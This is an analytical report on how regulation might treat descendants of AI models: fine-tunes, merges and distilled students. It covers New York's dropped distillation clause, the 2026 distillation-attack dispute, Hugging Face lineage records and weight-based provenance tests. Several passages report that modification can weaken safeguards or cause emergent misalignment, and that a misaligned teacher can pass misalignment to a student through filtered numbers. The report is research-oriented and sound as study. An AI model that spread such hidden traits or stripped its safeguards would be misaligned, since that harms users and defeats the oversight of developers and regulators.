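Williams and colleagues favour starting with the original developers, who would account for likely modifications in their risk assessments. Modifiers would receive guidance, and would face binding duties only if modified models caused enough harm. Those duties would apply to anyone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe the risk might have become unacceptable, which could include heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had taken effective countermeasures.

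This approach fits the evidence better than a compute threshold alone, because it covers attacks on safeguards that need little compute. It is weaker against accidents, since someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data may have no reason to suspect a problem. It could also miss the 8×10^24 FLOP example if "already regulated" meant only models with top-tier duties.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third test but add *consequence scanning*, a structured check for major risks from the modification. Whoever modified the model would become a provider if the modification failed either test. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would fail even if it took very little compute.

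Hacker and Holweg's scan avoids the expense of fully testing every fine-tune, but emergent misalignment is unexpected by definition, so a quick look at the data and purpose could easily miss it. The test may also cover too much. They would treat fine-tuning on news reports about crime allegations as a substantial modification if the model might then falsely accuse people. Many companies with no interest in frontier AI could become providers that way.

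They also propose that the original developer test the base model under general conditions and that the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it. If the base model remains available, investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful output as the modified version. If the base model doesn't produce that output, the modification is the likely cause. To make this comparison, investigators need to know which base model the modifier used.

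## Should a model trained on another model's outputs count as its descendant?

Fine-tuned and merged models contain weights from their base models, but a model trained on Model A's outputs acquires only behaviour from A. Whether it counts as A's descendant depends on how it learned from A and how much of A's behaviour it acquired.

### How a student learns from its teacher

Researchers first used distillation to shrink models they already had. They trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, and not only to produce the right answer. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

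*L* = −Σ *p*<sub>T</sub>(*w*) log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*w*)

where *p*<sub>T</sub>(*w*) and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token *w*. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the student also learns that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model usually see only text, so they train the student on the teacher's written answers, which can include its reasoning as well as its conclusions. For each token *w* that the teacher wrote, the loss is −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*w*).

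In reinforcement learning, a teacher can also score answers the student writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student might never train on a sentence the teacher wrote. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that people now use "distillation" for all of these methods. A law that attaches duties to distillation therefore has to specify which methods it covers.

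### New York's distillation clause

New York came close to regulating distilled models as descendants. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March, defined any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model as a frontier model too, even if it cost a few hundred dollars. The version that the Senate and Assembly passed in June counted a distilled model only if its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

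The teacher had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A distilled model could count as a teacher only if it met those tests itself, so coverage normally stopped after one generation. The student's cost was that of its final training run at published cloud prices, apparently excluding money spent on querying the teacher.

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of this definition narrowed the clause:

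- Reinforcement learning is not normally considered supervised learning, so a student that used its teacher only as a judge was probably outside the definition.
- A student as large as its teacher was outside it too. Developers of closed models often keep their size secret, so outsiders couldn't always have checked.
- Somebody had to compare the capabilities of the two models.

The clause looked like a lineage-based criterion, but applying it also required facts about cost, size and capability.

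Even if a student met all these conditions, its developer had duties only if it was a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A law firm's critique, Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), warns that a start-up with $30 million in capital would have had to write safety protocols after spending $5 million on distillation. That is wrong, because such a company couldn't have spent $100 million. The developer of Model A's student, at $8 million a model, would have had to train 13 of them to pass that threshold.

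Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the clause was meant to make New York's rules apply to companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly distilled larger models. The wording was poorly suited to that goal. When DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, no known model had used enough compute to qualify as a teacher. DeepSeek also put V3's direct development costs below $6 million, and it would have owed duties only if it had spent far more than that on models that met the definition.

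The clause was better suited to closing a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. A developer could train an "incognito" teacher above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell only a distilled student below the threshold. A developer that could afford to train such a teacher would probably have met New York's spending test, and would then have had to publish a safety protocol before releasing a student that met the definition.

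In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many models the clause would cover in mid-2025. Its answer was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It also predicted that by 2029 about six companies besides the frontier developers would be making $5 million distillations. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but it suggests that the clause was aimed at future models.

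### Why New York dropped it

The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the clause.

Hochul objected generally that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could refer to distillation, but it could equally refer to most of the act. None of the ten legislative findings that open the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) mentions distillation.

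The clause probably disappeared because Hochul replaced nearly the whole act, not because anyone had decided that distilled models were safe. Lapowsky reported before the signing that the governor wanted to replace the entire text with California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that preserved several original provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The compromise did not preserve the distillation clause. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained, "They just let China off the hook."

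From January 2027, New York will count a student model trained separately from its teacher as a frontier model only if the student's own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The amended act will still partly cover a teacher that its developer keeps secret, because large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. But the developer won't have to publish a transparency report for a student below that threshold, even if it sells the student.

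### The dispute of 2026

While New York was removing its clause, distillation was becoming a national security issue in Washington. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers differed enormously between laboratories:

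| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, but DeepSeek's methods were varied. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces training text, and grade answers against rubrics, which makes Claude a judge for reinforcement learning.

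Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, account metadata and other technical evidence. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, replies that the company has shared little of that evidence. He calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture because Anthropic would benefit if the government banned its Chinese competitors. Anthropic has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't fully check its account. But according to Just Security, OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

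The White House sided with the companies. In an April 23 memorandum, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The Next Web reports that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3.

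Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on the subject on April 15, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

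The theft bill would have the government identify foreign companies behind "model extraction attacks", and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize sanctions against them. As introduced, the bill defines an attack as unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used fraudulent credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, how narrowly they focused on particular capabilities, and whether it coordinated several accounts.

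This rule governs conduct, and it classifies models quite differently from a lineage-based criterion. Distilling Model A would not be an attack, because A has open weights. If A were closed, the same training could be an attack or an ordinary business arrangement, depending on the contract. The bill's definitions also don't make the student a covered model. A sanctioned laboratory could already have published the student's weights, and anyone who downloaded them would have no duty under the bill to assess their risks.

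### How much capability passes

Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors gain powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than developing them independently. If so, a distilled model is enough like a copy of its teacher that the law should arguably treat it as one. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. For example, it might learn to find software vulnerabilities without learning to refuse to help criminals.

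Sokhansanj replies that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the danger. It might significantly improve models near the frontier, or mainly help smaller ones, or do little more than confirm that a developer's own methods work. He points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models.

The number of exchanges, however, is a poor measure of what a student model learned. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, all 16.55 million would come to about 33 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers distilling highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek may also have obtained outputs from OpenAI, which Anthropic's figures wouldn't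 include. The counts therefore don't show that distillation was unimportant to DeepSeek's success, or that MiniMax's model, with 13 million exchanges, owes most of its ability to Claude.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax expected the outputs to be valuable. Measuring the actual gain would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs.

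Older experiments suggest that distillation saves compute, with estimates ranging from a factor of 2.5 to 10. Pistillo and Villalobos base the higher figure partly on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT using a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. That comparison shows a saving only to the extent that Orca matched ChatGPT's performance.

A teacher doesn't necessarily limit how good its student can become. In a 2018 reinforcement learning experiment, an agent with several specialist teachers performed 42 per cent better than one trained from scratch. But the White House memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, says that models from unauthorized campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". If that is right, a law that classified every student the same way as its teacher would overstate many students' capabilities.

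Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question before Congress imposes stronger restrictions. The center could test whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether existing open-weight models already give users the same help. These tests would be more useful than counting exchanges or comparing general benchmark scores.

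### Hidden traits

A student can also acquire traits that don't appear in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its numbers made the student misaligned too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

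These results give a reason to treat a student as its teacher's descendant, since a developer could inspect the training data and find nothing wrong. That reason applies mainly when the two share a base model, because the effect generally failed when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The result doesn't cover students that start from different weights.

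In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

The hidden channel is therefore a bigger concern when a company distils within its own family of models, or when hobbyists train one fine-tune of an open base on the outputs of another. In both cases the student already descends from the shared base through its weights. An unrelated model that a laboratory trains on Claude's answers is less likely to pick up hidden traits, though it can still learn bad habits visible in the text.

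### Where a line could fall

Without further limits, a lineage rule that covered every model trained on a covered model's outputs, and every model trained on that model's outputs in turn, would soon cover much of the industry, including many weak models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

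Developers can train on another model's outputs by accident, because the web pages they collect include unlabelled chatbot answers. If one such answer were enough to establish descent, almost every new language model would count as a descendant of ChatGPT.

A minimum share of model-written text wouldn't solve this. Suppose one developer trains on 15 trillion tokens from the web, and chatbots wrote 2 per cent of them. That is 300 billion tokens, none of them chosen for their origin. Another developer adds 1,000 carefully chosen answers from Model A to its training data, at 2,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. A share test would count the first model as a descendant of several chatbots and miss the second, even though the second developer was trying to copy A's abilities.

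A better test is whether the developer deliberately obtained a particular model's outputs for training. The developer knows this and can keep records of it. The test can also cover the use of a teacher model as a judge. The EU's rules on counting compute already separate private synthetic data from public data, although they exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The main weakness of the test is that an intermediary could publish a large collection of Model A's answers for others to download. A law could cover datasets whose publishers name the source model, but publishers might then stop naming it.

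Regulators still can't tell much about a student's capabilities from the fact that its developer deliberately used a teacher's outputs. New York dealt with this by requiring the student to have capabilities similar to the teacher's, as well as a minimum cost. But if a student is shown to be about as capable as a covered teacher, a capability test would usually cover it anyway. Ancestry is more useful before the student's capabilities are known, as a reason to test a cheaply trained model that falls below a compute threshold.

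The case for automatic coverage is stronger when a company distils its own covered model. The company knows exactly what the student learned from, can compare the two models, and already has to assess the teacher's risks, so requiring it to assess the student as well would add relatively little work. A company that distils a competitor's closed model can't examine the teacher's weights or training data, and if it broke the competitor's terms of service to get the outputs, it has a strong incentive to deny using a teacher.

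## How much of the ancestry of open-weight models is on record?

Developers often leave no record of their base models, even when they have nothing to hide. Those that distilled a competitor's model also have a reason to conceal it. Most of the evidence on model ancestry comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where uploaders don't have to name the model they started from.

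### Where developers record descent

Each model on Hugging Face has its own set of files, called a repository. It may include a *model card*, a text file that describes the model and has structured metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders "can" specify the base model in a metadata field. The uploader of Model A's small fine-tune would enter A's identifier, and the maker of the merge would list both parents. The site then classifies the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, and links it to its base.

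Even large companies such as IBM and NVIDIA have each published a model with the base model field left blank. A Hugging Face employee who posts as davanstrien proposed the missing entry for the IBM model in *add base model metadata* and for the NVIDIA model in *Add base model metadata*, and both companies accepted the change.

Licences can also record ancestry. The popular MIT and Apache-2.0 licences let anyone reuse a model, but people who redistribute it must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. If base models came with these notices and everyone kept them, many derivatives would name the base model's owner. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice.

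The law adds little to the record for most derivatives. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points to the EU AI Act's documentation duties and to a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls for provenance records across the supply chain. But the US framework is voluntary, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers. Someone who fine-tunes a model using less than a third of the compute used to train the original usually isn't a provider, and so has no duty under those rules to name the base model.

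### How many models name a base

In August 2025, 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (29.6 per cent) had a base-model tag, according to Jewitt and colleagues. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) had put the share below 30 per cent earlier that year.

The 1.35 million untagged models include some that developers trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, and derivatives whose uploaders left the field blank. The share of models with a missing parent is therefore below 70 per cent, but nobody knows how far below.

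The tags are still a big improvement on what researchers had a few years ago. In July 2023, *On the Origin of LLMs* grouped 15,821 language models by the similarity of their names, on the assumption that similar names meant similar models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) instead used metadata to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

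*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, or 90 per cent, descended from just 161 base models. This concentration would make a lineage-based criterion easier to apply, because a regulator could classify most of these models by deciding the status of those 161 base models. But this would work only for derivatives with a recorded link to one of them.

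Even the number of recorded links is uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a dataset with 3.02 million links among 1.86 million models. Xu and colleagues found only 1.03 million links in a later, larger collection, so the total depends heavily on how researchers extract and count links.

Estimates of how many models are documented also conflict. Horwitz and colleagues write that more than 60 per cent of models have no documentation at all, whereas Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67 per cent. A card may contain little information; the shortest was 11 characters long. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests software wrote them.

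*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40.0 per cent of people who publish models and 45.3 per cent of people who use them named undocumented base models as a critical barrier to tracing descent. Similar shares complained that information was scattered across several sites.

### What the audit by Xu and colleagues measured

Xu and colleagues collected all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They wanted to know whether licence restrictions on harmful uses, such as surveillance, remain visible as people build on a model. To find the links between models, they:

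- kept every base model listed in the metadata;
- searched the model cards for other evidence, such as "fine-tuned from" followed by a model's name, or name endings typical of quantised copies;
- matched the names to actual repositories, and discarded any they couldn't match and models that a card mentioned only for comparison.

This produced 1,033,781 links. Even if no model had more than one recorded parent, fewer than half of the repositories would have one.

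They checked the method by having GPT-5 read the cards and metadata of 417 repositories. After weighting the sample to represent the whole site, they estimated that 94.2 per cent of the extracted links were correct and that the method had found 93.8 per cent of the links it should have. The method agreed with GPT-5 on only 68.9 per cent of the repositories where GPT-5 found no parent. Because GPT-5 read the same public information as the extraction software, the test measures how well the software recovered declared links but can't measure how many links developers failed to declare.

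Next, Xu and colleagues used a rule-based program to identify licences that restrict harmful uses. They found that the share of descendants with visible evidence of such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps:

*R*(*h*) ≈ 2^(−*h*/1.31)

Here *h* is the number of steps from the original model. If the curve starts at 100 per cent, it falls to about 35 per cent after two steps and 12 per cent after four.

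The audit also asked whether an outsider could tell from public evidence which restrictions apply to a model. For this part, Xu and colleagues followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions, and put each descendant in one of four categories:

- **Decidable:** the licences of the model and its ancestors give a clear answer.
- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive licence, but an ancestor's licence says its restrictions apply to derivatives.
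- **Undecidable, missing:** the model itself has no licence that the researchers could classify.
- **Undecidable, ambiguous:** an ancestor has no such licence, or the model is a merge of parents with conflicting terms and too little evidence to resolve the conflict.

Xu and colleagues count both decidable and inconsistent models as auditable. These made up 38 per cent of models one step from the original, sometimes more than half at two to four steps, 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. The share can rise between steps because each step contains different models. They define the *governance horizon* as the first step at which no more than 20 per cent of models are auditable. This puts the horizon at seven steps, whereas a cut-off of 40 per cent would put it at one.

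These figures may overstate how much evidence is missing. The researchers classified a licence as restrictive if it limited harmful uses, permissive if it was on a recognised list, and unknown otherwise. Under that rule as written, a clearly stated non-commercial licence with no ban on harmful uses would count as "unknown".

Xu and colleagues could trace every model in this group back to its source, but most of the models lacked usable evidence about licence terms. The 9 per cent figure is therefore not the share of models with known ancestry. A law that covered all descendants of Model A could still cover a model whose licence had disappeared, as long as the links back to A remained.

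The audit can't test those links. If a developer fine-tunes Model A but never mentions Model A, the result looks like an original model, and its descendants appear to belong to a separate family. Small gaps in the record add up over a long chain. For example, if each developer independently had an 80 per cent chance of naming the immediate parent, only 21 per cent of models seven steps down would have a complete record.

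Xu and colleagues compared their results with PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strongly restrictive) and followed packages that depend on strongly restrictive ones. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. One likely reason is that software needs a list of its dependencies to install, whereas a fine-tuned model runs without naming its base. The comparison is loose because the PyPI figures measure how restrictive the licences are, not whether anyone can find them.

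### Simulating a fix

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with unknown terms. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms of its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors' terms agree. The third requires every model to have declared terms, so a model inherits them where possible, and the site treats it as restricted by default if no ancestor has readable terms.

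The simulation applied each rule to a random share of the models with unknown terms. Without any rule, the horizon is seven steps. The average results were:

| Share of unknown models the rule reaches | Inherit strictest terms | Inherit if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 | More than 30 |

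Mandatory declaration therefore helps at moderate levels of enforcement, but only slightly until it reaches most models. The 19.8 figure is also uncertain, since simulated results at that level ranged from 8 to more than 30 and the paper's point estimate is only 9.

Even with perfect enforcement, inheritance rules do nothing for what Xu and colleagues call orphan lineages, in which no ancestor has readable terms. The simplest case is a model with no declared origin and no licence. The horizon covers only descendants of models with use restrictions. Each of them has restrictions to inherit, which is why inheritance still pushes the horizon past 30 steps when it reaches every model. Orphans presumably affect the results through merges, when one parent comes from a restricted family and the other has unknown terms.

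A lineage-based criterion such as "covered if the base model is covered" gives no answer when the base model is unknown, so legislators would need a default. Treating such models as covered would burden people who trained small models from scratch and never filled in the form, but treating them as not covered would give developers a reason to leave it blank.

The simulation supports that analogy but doesn't test it. It kept the recorded links fixed and filled in only licence terms, so it can't show what would happen if developers had to name their base models. It also counted a restrictive default as a success whether or not the model's real ancestors had any restrictions.

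### A base model that outsiders identified

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention the model's open-weight base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer, Fynn, found a reference to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's servers. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked the company to confirm or deny that Kimi K2.5 was the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) named the base in a March 21 update. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have named it, and Cursor later described the base in a technical paper.

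The forum user also quoted a clause in Kimi's licence that requires a product to display the Kimi name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The omission wasn't necessarily a breach, because Moonshot said Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by another company, Fireworks AI.

The companies therefore knew where Composer 2 came from, while the public found out from a stray identifier. If Cursor had renamed the model in its software, outsiders might have taken much longer to notice. Cases like this cannot show how common undisclosed base models are, because they include only the ones that someone discovered.

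Composer's ancestry has since become a political issue. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told two House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

### Missing, false, ambiguous and private records

An outsider may be unable to find a model's base for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

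| Record | Example involving Model A | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The uploader of the small fine-tune leaves the base-model field blank | Asking the uploader, or evidence from the weights |
| False | The uploader names another base or says the model is original | Evidence from the weights |
| Ambiguous | The merge's card says "based on Model A" without naming the two fine-tunes | Exact identifiers for every parent |
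| Private | The firm that trained A further documents this only internally | A legal power to demand the documents |

Researchers have counted blank metadata fields but know much less about how often the entries are false. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect. That figure combines missing and incorrect entries and covers other fields as well, so it doesn't show how often developers name the wrong base model. Xu and colleagues accepted every base model listed in the metadata, so any false entry would have ended up in their family graph.

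Doubtful licence labels are better documented. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded parent–child pairs, usually towards more permissive terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement, yet Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT. Some of these labels may contradict the original terms even though the developer named the right base. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) treats licences marked "other" as unknown because finding and interpreting the actual terms takes too long.

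Private records may be the largest category. Horwitz and colleagues say that companies and research laboratories hold many more models in private repositories than there are in public ones, though they give no count. The audit by Xu and colleagues left out repositories with restricted access. Some of these models may have excellent records that a regulator could request. But an anonymous uploader who left a field blank may be impossible to find, and one who gave false information may do so again. In these cases, a regulator would have to look for signs of descent in the model itself.

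## Can descent be proved from the model itself?

A *provenance test* is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. It can work even if a developer has left the base-model field blank or lied about it, because the evidence comes from the models' weights, their answers to the same questions, or traces of the order in which the base model saw its training data. Weights give the strongest evidence, but a regulator would need legal powers to get a closed model's weights.

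A test can miss a real descendant or flag an unrelated model. The share of unrelated models it flags is its *false-positive rate*. Some tests calculate this rate from the randomness of training. Others estimate it from a sample of unrelated models, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample.

### Comparing weights

Developers fill a new network with random numbers before they train it. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order makes no difference to what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random numbers therefore end up with their units in unrelated orders, but a fine-tuned copy keeps its base model's order.

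In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this to test whether two models with the same architecture are related. They match each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely. Even in a layer with only 10 units, a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The test therefore gives an exact *p-value*, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as well as these two do, whatever data the developers trained on.

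Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as were used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. That exceeds the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would normally treat a modified model as new, but the test still detected its descent.

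Reordering the hidden units defeats this version of the test without changing what the model does. A second version first realigns the units by how they respond to inputs. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs fell roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should. It also works across different architectures. For example, it identified which of Llama 3.1 8B's layers Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

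Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose a quicker method that ignores the order of the units from the start. A transformer consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. For each block, they multiply the weights leading out of the hidden units by the weights leading into them:

*M* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>

Any reordering of the units cancels out in this product. Independently trained models still have something in common, because training pushes *M* towards a multiple of the identity matrix *I*. Thakur and Khoury subtract that part:

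*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *d* is the number of rows. The lineage score is the average similarity of *R* across matching blocks. Identical models score 1 and unrelated models score close to 0. On small language models with 30 million parameters, the results were:

| Relation to the base model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 6 | 0.999 |
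| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70 per cent | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 |

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of similar size. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The method works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width.

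Both weight tests classify a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. They would therefore classify Model A's student as unrelated to Model A, which is the right answer only if the law doesn't count distillation as descent.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 suggests. Thakur and Khoury flag a model if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison group. With *n* independent models in the group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so seven models give 1 in 8. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 999 independently trained models of the same shape, and few architectures have nearly that many.

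### The dispute over Pangu

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group called HonestAGI publicly alleged, based on a weight comparison, that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) present the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They took four matrices from the attention part of each layer and calculated how widely the numbers in each matrix varied. This gave four curves per model, showing how the variation changed from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

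Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said it had developed the model independently and had not made it by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab did say it had referred to other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the further evidence zhangxinyue (2025) reports, a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, because a developer can reuse another company's software and still train its own weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder noted, though an archived copy remained.

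The correlation justified investigation but did not prove descent. Each curve has one point per layer, 48 for Qwen2.5-14B, so the method reduces billions of weights to a couple of hundred numbers. Those points may not be independent evidence, because neighbouring layers may resemble each other. Yoon and colleagues checked that known derivatives, including one that Alibaba had converted into a mixture of experts, keep their base model's curves. This shows that the method can detect descent, but not how often unrelated models would reach a correlation of 0.927. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which suggests that similar training methods can produce similar curves.

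Both models' weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware could try a stronger test, such as the version by Zhu and colleagues that works across architectures. The result would matter most under a lineage rule. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which would probably make it the provider of a new model under the EU's one-third test even if it had started from Qwen.

### Comparing answers

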